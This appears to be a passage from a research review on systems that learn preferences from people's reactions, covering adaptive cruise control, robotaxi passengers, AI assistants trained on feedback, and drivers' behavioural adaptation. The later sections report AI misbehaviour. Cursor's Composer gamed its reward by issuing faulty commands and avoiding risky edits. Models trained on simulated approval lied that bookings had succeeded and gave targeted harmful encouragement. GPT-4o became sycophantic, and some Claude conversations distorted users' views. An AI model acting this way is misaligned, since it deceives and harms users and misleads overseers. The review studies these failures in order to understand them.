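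From the remaining 140 overtakes, the software identified three typical patterns of acceleration: strong, moderate and almost flat. It then learned to use the conditions just before an overtake, such as the car's speed and how far that was below the target speed, to predict which pattern the driver would want. It chose correctly in 89.29% of test cases (25 of 28). A further step adjusts the chosen pattern to the situation. The results are promising, but they cover only one driver and come from comparisons with recordings. The researchers have only begun a simulator study of how a driver responds to the system.

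Overrides on their own give an unrepresentative picture of a driver. In this study, 49 of the 52 overrides fell into the two stronger patterns, while 61 of the 88 manual overtakes fell into the flat one. The driver tended to override when the car was stuck close behind a slower vehicle and well below its target speed. A system that learned only from those moments would model the driver as always in a hurry. Including manual driving in the training data helps correct this.

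The opposite approach counts inaction as approval. Schwager and colleagues describe a robotics method called *expert intervention learning*, in which a person watches a machine and takes over when it goes wrong. Training strengthens what the machine does while the person leaves it alone. It weakens the behaviour from shortly before each intervention until shortly before the person hands back control. This uses far more of the data, and it is reasonable when the watcher is an expert who steps in at every mistake.

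A commuter listening to the radio, by contrast, may tolerate a change without liking it. If her car shortens its headway from 2 seconds to 1.6 and she doesn't intervene, the method treats every uneventful morning as further evidence that she likes 1.6. Discarding those mornings avoids the error, but then the system can't learn that she is content. The Porsche rule is a compromise that keeps the car's plan wherever the driver doesn't intervene, but it never checks whether she would choose that plan.

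### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Learning from manual driving makes sense only if people want the car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether they do with 15 students. The students first drove in a simulator, and at a later session they rode through the same traffic situations in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

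Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks, and six of the 15 students never preferred another style to their own. In one task, the students drove so cautiously that they preferred a slightly bolder style.

In each task, between 80% and 93% of participants chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% had failed to identify their own. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have. So people asked whether they want a car that drives like them may confidently say yes while picturing a style that isn't theirs.

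Later studies also found that people prefer gentler driving. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a moving simulator to drive people along country roads. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 gave a passive style an average comfort score of 8.40, compared with 7.06 for a replay of their own driving and 5.80 for a sporty style. The passive style also moved away from oncoming traffic more than the others did, which may partly explain its higher score.

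In the same study, only 15% of participants clearly noticed that the driving styles differed in how they reacted to oncoming vehicles, yet oncoming vehicles made people noticeably less relaxed in every style except the passive one. People can prefer a behaviour without being able to name it. Questionnaires and menus can miss such preferences, which is an argument for learning from reactions.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026), Shah, Weber and Luedtke had 14 people drive a simulator and then adjust an automated car's driving style on a touchscreen. Both careful and aggressive drivers chose lower speeds, smoother acceleration and longer headways than in their own driving.

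Other research supports the idea that people are more comfortable in a car that drives as they do. Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, compared three automated styles with participants' own driving on the same simulated route. People were more comfortable when the car's speed, lane position and some other measures were closer to their own. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, took 42 Mercedes-Benz employees onto a real motorway in an automated car that drove defensively. Drivers whose own style ranged from very defensive to moderate found it more comfortable than more aggressive drivers did, although both groups felt equally safe.

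These findings conflict less than they seem to. A careful driver might keep a headway of 2.2 seconds and want 2.4 from an automated car, while a brisk driver might keep 1.2 seconds and want 1.8. Both want the car to drive more gently than they do. But if both ride in a car that keeps 2.4 seconds, the careful driver will be happier, and a researcher who compares the two will find that people like cars that drive as they do. Peng's thesis contains both patterns. The defensive style was the most comfortable for both thrill-seekers and cautious people, and matching a person's own driving helped on some measures, such as speed, but might make things worse on others, such as jerky sideways movement.

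The earlier studies that Vasile and colleagues review don't all agree. In one, participants preferred their own driving style. In another, they wanted a more defensive style in every situation except changing lanes, where they wanted a more aggressive one. Preferences seem to depend on the manoeuvre, so a single setting from "calm" to "sporty" can't capture them. Most of this research took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt, with small groups of students, employees or other volunteers. It measured what people wanted on early rides in an unfamiliar kind of car, so some of their caution may wear off.

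On this evidence, a driver's own style is a reasonable starting point but a poor target. It would be safer to start with something gentler and adjust it according to how people react while the system is driving. Those reactions can also mislead, because someone who presses the accelerator is driving again for those few seconds and may accelerate harder than they would want a machine to. The averaging in the Porsche rule allows for this, while Xu and colleagues treat the acceleration during an override as the correct answer. Months of using cruise control may also change how closely a person follows the car ahead when driving by hand, so that manual driving is no longer independent evidence of what they want.

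### Asking passengers

In a robotaxi there may be nobody with access to the pedals. In *Adaptive Driving Agent*, a project by General Motors and Bar-Ilan University, Goldman, Harounian and colleagues (2020) tried to let passengers talk to an automated car as they would to a taxi driver.

The car in their simulator had ten technical settings, including how smoothly it braked and the minimum distance it kept. In early trials, people understood the settings but couldn't work out which ones to change, or by how much. The researchers replaced them with eight everyday requests, such as more speed, less gap or more comfort. Passengers made these requests on a tablet, so the system didn't have to process speech, which a real taxi would have to do. When a passenger made a request in the first experiment, the experimenter paused the ride, asked what the passenger meant and adjusted the car until the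 passenger got the change they wanted.

Across three experiments, 94 people took four simulated rides of about five minutes each through San Francisco:

| People | Starting style | Car adapts by itself | Average requests per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Two calm rides and two aggressive ones | No | 21.1 |
| 30 | Chosen by the passenger from three | No | 12.2 |
| 34 | Chosen by the passenger from three | Yes | 7.4 |

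The first drop is not surprising, since everyone in the first group had to take two aggressively driven rides. The second drop is better evidence of learning, although it compares different groups of people.

To adapt by itself, the car had to predict when a passenger was about to complain. A neural network used 24 measurements, such as speed, braking and the number of nearby cars, taken over 5.5 seconds. It could predict a request 2.5 seconds in advance. When it did, the software looked up the nine most similar moments in its records and made the change that passengers had most often asked for then.

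The network was right 95.44% of the time on test data, but that number is hard to interpret because discomfort is rare and the researchers added artificial examples to balance their data. If passengers were uncomfortable during 2% of an ordinary ride, a program that always predicted comfort would be right 98% of the time but useless. The area under the curve (AUC) is a better measure. The network scored 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that, given one moment just before a complaint and one without a complaint, the network would rate the first as riskier 85% of the time.

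The participants in *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset for estimating trust and comfort in automated vehicles, mostly reported high levels of both, so it too has few examples of discomfort to learn from.

A more basic problem is that Goldman and colleagues counted passengers as comfortable whenever they made no request. On average the car made 19.7 changes on its own initiative, of which passengers "accepted" 16.2 and corrected 3.75. Those two figures add up to roughly the total, so accepting a change seems to have meant little more than not objecting to it. A passenger's silence is as ambiguous as a viewer's, because people put up with a lot from taxi drivers without complaining.

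### Asking after every manoeuvre

One way around silence is to require an answer. In a pilot at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, Kalabic, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles*, put three people in a moving seat and asked them after each manoeuvre whether they had liked it. The passengers pressed one button for yes and another for no. (The "haptic feedback" in the paper's full title refers to the motion that the passengers felt.)

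The system learned four numbers for each person: the highest acceptable acceleration, braking and cornering force, and how much acceleration is acceptable during a turn. For the first three, each "yes" raised the limit and each "no" lowered it. A change in a passenger's answer meant that a limit was close, so the system then took smaller steps. Within 10 to 12 minutes it had settled on different values for each of the three.

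This procedure finds the limit of what a person will accept, because a passenger who says that she liked the braking gets harder braking next time, until she objects. To guard against this, the researchers told people to judge whether a ride was comfortable and not merely tolerable. That may have helped, but the procedure still can't settle on a comfortable middle, because every approval leads to a stronger setting. If people get used to harder braking during the test, their limit will rise too. One of the three people tested rejected a level of cornering and then repeatedly approved it, though the researchers suspect that this was partly because the simulator couldn't reproduce the sustained sideways force of a bend.

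Xiang and Guo (2022), in *Comfort Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning with In-Situ Human Feedback*, used feedback that passengers gave during the ride to train the car. Their system also tried to correct what they call "improper human driving expectations". This can be justified, since a passenger who expects a car to tailgate is better off losing that expectation than having it met. But when a system is designed to change passengers' expectations, rising comfort scores could mean that the car has improved, that the passenger has changed, or both.

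### Faces, heart rates and brain signals

In principle, a car could read passengers' body signals instead of asking them questions. *Your Ride, Your Rules* (Bao and Li, 2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to interpret a passenger's facial expressions, heart rate, brain activity and spoken commands. A second copy of the model describes the traffic, and a third uses both outputs to suggest how the car should drive.

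No passenger has ridden in the car. The researchers took recordings of 43 people from a public dataset on emotions and fed them into a driving simulation. The dataset had no category for impatience, so they relabelled anger as impatience. They also decided when the imaginary passenger would be satisfied. In one test, they supplied signals of impatience until the car had sped up, and signals of relaxation afterwards.

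The simulated car responded strongly. Approaching a traffic light, it settled at about 60 km/h for a "very impatient" passenger and 26 km/h for a "very anxious" one. But the tests couldn't show whether a real passenger would have relaxed when the car sped up, or whether the frown that prompted the change had anything to do with the driving. Someone may look angry because of a phone call. The commuter's pedal press is also ambiguous, but she did intend it for the car.

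The prototype's response to a passenger's mood also affects people outside the car. It stopped an average of 1.67 metres from a pedestrian when the passenger was very impatient and 6.04 metres away when the passenger was very anxious. Both distances were above the researchers' 1.5-metre minimum, but the pedestrian had no say in how close the car stopped.

### Prototypes and products

Engineers at Porsche, General Motors, Toyota and Mitsubishi Electric helped carry out the research described here, and Renault supported the overtaking study. The companies' cars don't necessarily learn in these ways. The Porsche study, for example, started from a function already on sale, but its learning rule ran only in a simulator.

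The features described for customers are simpler. Kia's cruise control learns only from manual driving. Research on people's own driving styles gives reason to doubt this approach. According to Bao and Li, Tesla lets people choose between "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive" modes. Choosing a mode is explicit feedback, so the car doesn't have to infer the person's mood.

The gap between research and practice may be even wider for robotaxis. Bao and Li wrote in 2025 that automated vehicles mainly responded to traffic and treated the people inside as passive occupants. Their own prototype doesn't show that any operator learns from passengers' faces. A camera in the cabin doesn't show this either, because an operator's policies determine what it may do with the video.

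## How AI assistants learn from conversations and ratings

Someone using an AI assistant can explain what is wrong, whereas a driver who dislikes what the car is doing can only press a pedal or change a setting. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The assistant can correct the recipe straight away because its input includes the conversation so far. The company that runs the assistant can also make the message affect later conversations by storing it or training on it.

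### Memory and training

An assistant's language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on the text it receives and on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Memory adds text to what the model receives without changing its weights. Software saves a note, such as "this user is vegan", and includes it in that person's later conversations. The note affects only that person, and deleting it removes its effect. Training changes the weights, so if the company trains its shared model on the pasta conversation, the change can affect everyone. Other users might then get recipes without cheese, and there is no single entry to delete to fix this.

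Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model check which complaints in real conversations should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. It selected only 47.9% of them. Many of the others, such as a request for a vegan recipe, reflected one person's wishes and belong in a personal profile, if they are kept at all.

Some methods fall between memory and training. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal activity during its first answer with that after the user has asked for changes. It averages the difference over a user's past conversations and adds the result to the model's activity whenever that user asks something new. The weights don't change, but the user can't read the stored numbers as they could read a note. In tests with 40 simulated users, an AI judge preferred the adjusted answers by a margin equivalent to winning about four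 comparisons in five.

A model's notes can also be used to train it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes notes about what it has learned from its attempts at a task. It is then trained to act without the notes as it previously did with them. The researchers tested this only on two text-based games. If a company did the same with notes about users, deleting a note after training would not undo its effect on the model.

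### What people write next

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
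| The same request repeated with nothing added | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

People were about 20 times as likely to ask for a correction as to express praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were attempts to get a better answer. New requests are harder to interpret because someone who changes the subject may have got what they needed or given up.

A correction contains more information than a thumbs-down, since it often describes a better answer. But to train on it, engineers have to turn a sentence into changes to the model's weights.

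### Rescoring a reply in hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that models can often fix an answer after a user complains about it. Their method, a form of *self-distillation*, trains the model to give, on the first try, the answer it would have given if it had known about the complaint.

Their example is a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats that they asked for YES or NO only. The method then works as follows:

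1. Software records the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer when it wrote it.
2. It gives the same model the original question again, this time with the user's complaint added as a hint.
3. The model does not write a new answer. Instead, the software calculates how probable each token of the old answer has now become.
4. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.
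5. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely in future and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In symbols, the score of token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where π is the model's probability, x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before token i. With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might score like this:

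| Token | Probability before | Probability after the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

The largest penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have stopped. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

If the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, using it as a hint changes little and the scores stay close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with a user who asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is. They occasionally found small positive scores after a change of subject, so the method sometimes counts this as weak approval.

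They trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected for its feedback. As a check, they also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations picked at random:

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
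| Maths and coding (Arena-Hard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most of them shrink or disappear with random conversations, but the model improved slightly at following instructions without anyone labelling the data. It wasn't simply copying the recorded answers, since a smaller model trained to imitate them fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on general requests.

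The same method can adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after just 50 interactions. In another test, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its style. This is useful if the person has changed their mind. But the method has no means of identifying why a preference changed, so it would follow an induced change just as readily.

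Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method increases the hidden reward that drives the user's replies. If a user responds best to flattery, that reward includes flattery. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Rewriting the reply

Jin and colleagues' method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction*, creates new answers instead of rescoring old ones. When a user asks for a correction, a model rewrites its answer, and training teaches it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For requests without feedback, the model writes 64 answers, and a separate reward model scores them against a written summary of the user's preferences, compiled from their earlier conversations. Training then favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

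To find out how much the users contributed, the researchers also trained versions that rewrote answers without seeing the feedback, or scored them without the summary. The first column of results shows how often, as a percentage, an AI judge simulating the user preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original. The second column covers general requests not tied to a particular user.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Judged for the user | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
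|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Scores without the user summary | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Scores with the user summary | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Most of the improvement came without any information from users. Users' feedback and history added three to six points when the judge considered the individual user, but less than one point on general requests. Ten human participants preferred both trained models to the untrained one in over 70% of comparisons, but that test doesn't separate the users' contribution from the rest.

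Jin and colleagues' method also depends heavily on filtering. It discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without these filters, training on rewrites improved the first score by only 2.5 points. The reward model therefore determines which of the users' corrections are used, so the method works only if the model can identify good corrections.

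### What users notice and judges miss

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of people's feedback improved models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. It concluded that such feedback was a noisy signal for learning.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the problem lies partly in how researchers measure improvement. They took 1,000 answers that real users had complained about and asked two models to revise them, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the answers with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed 53% with it and 26% without.

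They then took the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge to compare it with the revision made without feedback. The judge picked the one that worked in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. In further tests, the revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favour. A filter with the same weakness could throw out corrections that only a user could have supplied.

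The figures for real conversations need some caution. Another AI model decided whether each problem was fixed by checking whether the revision addressed the complaint. This favours revisions made with the complaint in view, and the model's verdicts agreed poorly with a human's. The researchers therefore also took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version. They knew what a correct fix looked like for these, and agreement with a human was much higher. In this test, the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the judge chose the working fix in 54.6% of the cases that mattered. The experiments did not test whether training on the complaints makes a model better.

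The main case for learning from users is that they know things about their task that hired raters and AI judges don't. Someone who runs a piece of code finds out that it crashes, while a hired rater who only reads it may not. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped a plan to have people compare the revisions because the answers were so long and covered so many subjects that annotators struggled to track the details. Jin and colleagues add that paid annotators judge isolated answers, without the history and purposes that real users bring. The evidence that AI judges miss what users notice is more direct than the evidence about hired raters.

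### Training on whether programmers accept code

Programming is well suited to learning from people's reactions because users can often test the code they are given. Cursor, a code editor, has trained two of its models on programmers' reactions.

The first, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which they accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward is

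0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The company released a new version to users, collected their reactions and was ready for the next round of training within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain was mostly fewer interruptions.

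The second model, Composer, carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company could release an improved version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. An edit staying in the code is better evidence of quality than a user accepting it at first glance, although flawed code can stay too.

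Composer also learned to score well without doing better work. The engineers had been discarding cases in which the model issued a faulty command, so it began issuing faulty commands on tasks it would probably have failed, which avoided the penalty. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward.

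Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get something done and will object. They also point out that people are much harder to simulate than computers, so training on live reactions avoids simulation errors. Both arguments are strongest when users can see that something has gone wrong.

### When politeness counts as success

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when users are polite about failures or can't see them. In the main experiments, a very small language model tried 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and trained each night on the attempts a judge accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from about 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

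Kongsilp then replaced this judge with a second model that saw only the request and the simulated customer's reaction. Three of five test runs collapsed after the first night. In each, the new judge had accepted one to three failed attempts because the customer had warmly thanked the assistant for trying and then left. After training on these attempts, the assistant more or less stopped buying anything.

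An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Nearly all the lessons were still correct, but there were only about two a day, and Kongsilp couldn't establish why the scores fell. Scores also rose early and then fell when the model judged its own attempts.

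In a customer-service simulation, the customer couldn't see whether the assistant had changed a booking or an order. The judge that selected conversations for the assistant to learn from interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models tested went from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4% in a month. Learning from failed conversations explains only part of this drop, since the same model fell to 13% when it learned only from real successes.

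These models were far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A service that pools millions of reactions also wouldn't collapse because of one polite customer. But more data doesn't help if users keep thanking the assistant when it has failed in ways they can't see.

### Training on simulated approval

Earlier research had shown that training on approval can lead to worse behaviour than failing to complete a few tasks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The simulations covered therapy-style chats, travel bookings, personal advice and political questions.

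Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Users gave worse ratings when the assistant admitted that a booking had failed, and they couldn't see the error themselves. The trained model told them the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-style chats, it encouraged users to act on urges such as drug use if they rated such encouragement highly.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This earned the highest score, because encouraging everyone would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%. The same ability to adapt to individuals would count as good personalization if the ratings reflected what was good for each user.

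The researchers tried several remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, in some tests as much as 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour barely decreased, but the model did better on standard safety tests.
- They used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying to discouraging people from travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.
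- They checked the trained models with public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because it usually justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

The experiments used only simulated users, some of them unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would in a real product. The following year, a milder problem occurred in practice at OpenAI.

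### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this made its answers less accurate or its advice worse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

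The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The ratings were probably not the only cause, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases, stored facts about users made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory generally increased it. OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

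User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. The paid testers had noticed a problem that the users' ratings had not revealed, whereas a programmer who runs faulty code can find an error that paid testers missed. Users may overlook sycophancy because flattery is pleasant and any harm to their judgement may come later.

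OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release.

### How people rate conversations that may disempower them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) presents evidence that the problem extends beyond one faulty update. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, without seeing users' messages. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace their value judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values.

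The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote messages to partners or relatives that users appeared to send word for word.

The researchers then examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an assistant directly on these ratings would therefore tend to make such conversations more common.

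This result is a correlation among people who chose to give ratings, and they may differ from other users. These people may also have liked something else about the conversations, such as the emotional support. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

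Better reward models don't automatically solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues used prompts written for the purpose to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher and didn't reliably discourage such answers.

In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many later regretted it. "It wasn't me", one of them wrote. Any thumbs-up on the draft would have come before the regret and counted in the draft's favour. In a similar number of cases, users adopted false beliefs that Claude supported, and some ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended, so even a rating at the end would probably have been positive.

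## How automated driving changes the risks drivers accept

Training a system on people's reactions works best if their preferences don't change while it learns. Driving is a good setting for testing this because researchers can measure how closely people follow other cars before and after they use automated driving.

In traffic research, *behavioural adaptation* means changes in road users' behaviour that follow the introduction of a new system but were not its purpose. Anti-lock brakes are a classic example. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, cite research in which drivers followed other vehicles more closely once their cars had these brakes, which presumably offset some of the safety benefit. Adaptation can also make driving safer. One driver they interviewed kept further back to avoid setting off a collision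 warning.

Headway is a convenient measure of the risk a driver accepts. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the headway is roughly how much time the second driver has to start braking after the first brakes. Zhang, Masoud and Masoud, in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, cite experiments in which reaction times ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 seconds. A two-second headway is therefore usually enough, while half a second leaves hardly any margin.

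### Following at half a second

In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 32 people for a moving simulator at the University of Leeds and analysed the driving of 28. On a simulated city road, each person first drove manually behind another car for about five minutes. An automated system then took over for about five minutes at a time, and the person drove manually again after each automated stretch. The system kept a headway of 1.5 seconds in one run and 0.5 seconds in the other, and the order varied between participants. At the 40 mph limit, those headways are about 27 and 9 metres.

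The average headway in manual driving fell from 3.78 seconds before automation to about 2.7 seconds afterwards. It fell further when the system had followed more closely, and when the same car was still ahead as the driver took over:

| Situation before the manual drive | Fall in average headway |
|---|---|
| System followed at 1.5 seconds | 0.90 s |
| System followed at 0.5 seconds | 1.25 s |
| Same car still ahead at the handover | 1.23 s |
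| Car ahead left and a new one joined later | 0.92 s |

Some drivers were free to watch the road during the automated stretches, while others played a game on a touchscreen. Headways fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the gap could influence drivers without their watching it continuously. But the players may have glanced up, and everyone saw the car ahead around the handover.

When the system kept a half-second gap, 84% of the drivers disagreed that the distance was safe, whereas 76% thought a 1.5-second gap was safe. Yet the drivers followed more closely after experiencing the shorter gap.

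Louw and colleagues conclude that drivers were unaware of having changed. Drivers gave no clear answer about whether the automation had affected how they drove, and after the short setting their answers were unrelated to their actual headways. The evidence is a little weaker than the conclusion. After the short setting, 92% said, correctly, that they had not kept the same distance as the system, as their headways averaged about 2.5 seconds. After the long setting, answers and headways correlated at −0.34, which the researchers take to mean that drivers believed the opposite of what they had done. Depending on how the researchers scored the change, it could also mean that the drivers who noticed a difference were following more closely.

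The drop in headway of more than a second probably overstates the effect of automation. Drivers usually keep a headway of between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds, so the baseline of 3.78 seconds was unusually long, and Louw and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been unfamiliar with the simulator and the road. The baseline drive always came first and no group drove manually throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation from that of drivers settling in. Even after automation, the average headway was longer than usual.

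The difference between the two settings is better evidence. Headways fell by 0.35 seconds more after the shorter setting, which is about six metres at 40 mph. Every driver tried both settings, in varying order, so settling in can't easily explain the difference.

### A comparison group and a quick recovery

An earlier German simulator experiment, which Louw and colleagues cite in support of their findings, did include people who drove manually throughout. In the automated group, 19 people drove for 12 km behind a car travelling at 100 km/h. The system then followed that car for 33 km at a headway of 0.3 seconds, or about eight metres, and then they drove another 12 km manually. Their average headway fell from 2.7 to 2.1 seconds, and some came as close as 0.5 seconds. The car ahead pulled away at the handover, so they had to choose a new distance rather than keep the one the system had set.

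The 22 people in the comparison group drove the whole 60 km by hand, and their headways grew longer over time. Time at the wheel therefore can't easily explain why headways fell in the group that used automation. It may explain why drivers in both groups wandered more within their lane as the session went on. The researchers added the comparison group later, at a different university, so they did not assign people to the two groups at random.

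The effect on headway shrank steadily during the final drive. After about 10 km, or six minutes at 100 km/h, people were back to roughly the headway they had kept just before the automation. Some of this increase in headway may not have been recovery, since headways also rose in the comparison group.

This quick recovery makes it hard to argue from these experiments that automation permanently changes what drivers want. Twenty minutes of very close following changed how people drove for a few minutes, with no sign that it changed what they would choose the next day. The manual drives in Leeds lasted only about five minutes each, so they may have ended before the drivers could recover. Neither experiment shows what happens to someone who uses automation twice a day for years. The after-effects might build up, or the driver might learn to correct for them.

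Cruise control that learns from manual driving may store a temporary after-effect of automated driving as the driver's preference if it records her in the minutes after she takes over.

### Drivers who aren't using the system

Automated vehicles can also affect how people nearby drive. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014), 30 people followed a car on a simulated motorway, on some drives alongside platoons, which are lines of automated vehicles travelling close together. People followed the car ahead more closely when the vehicles in the platoons were 0.3 seconds apart than when they were 1.4 seconds apart, and they spent more time less than a second behind it. The effect did not carry over from one drive to the next, so it too seems to be short-lived.

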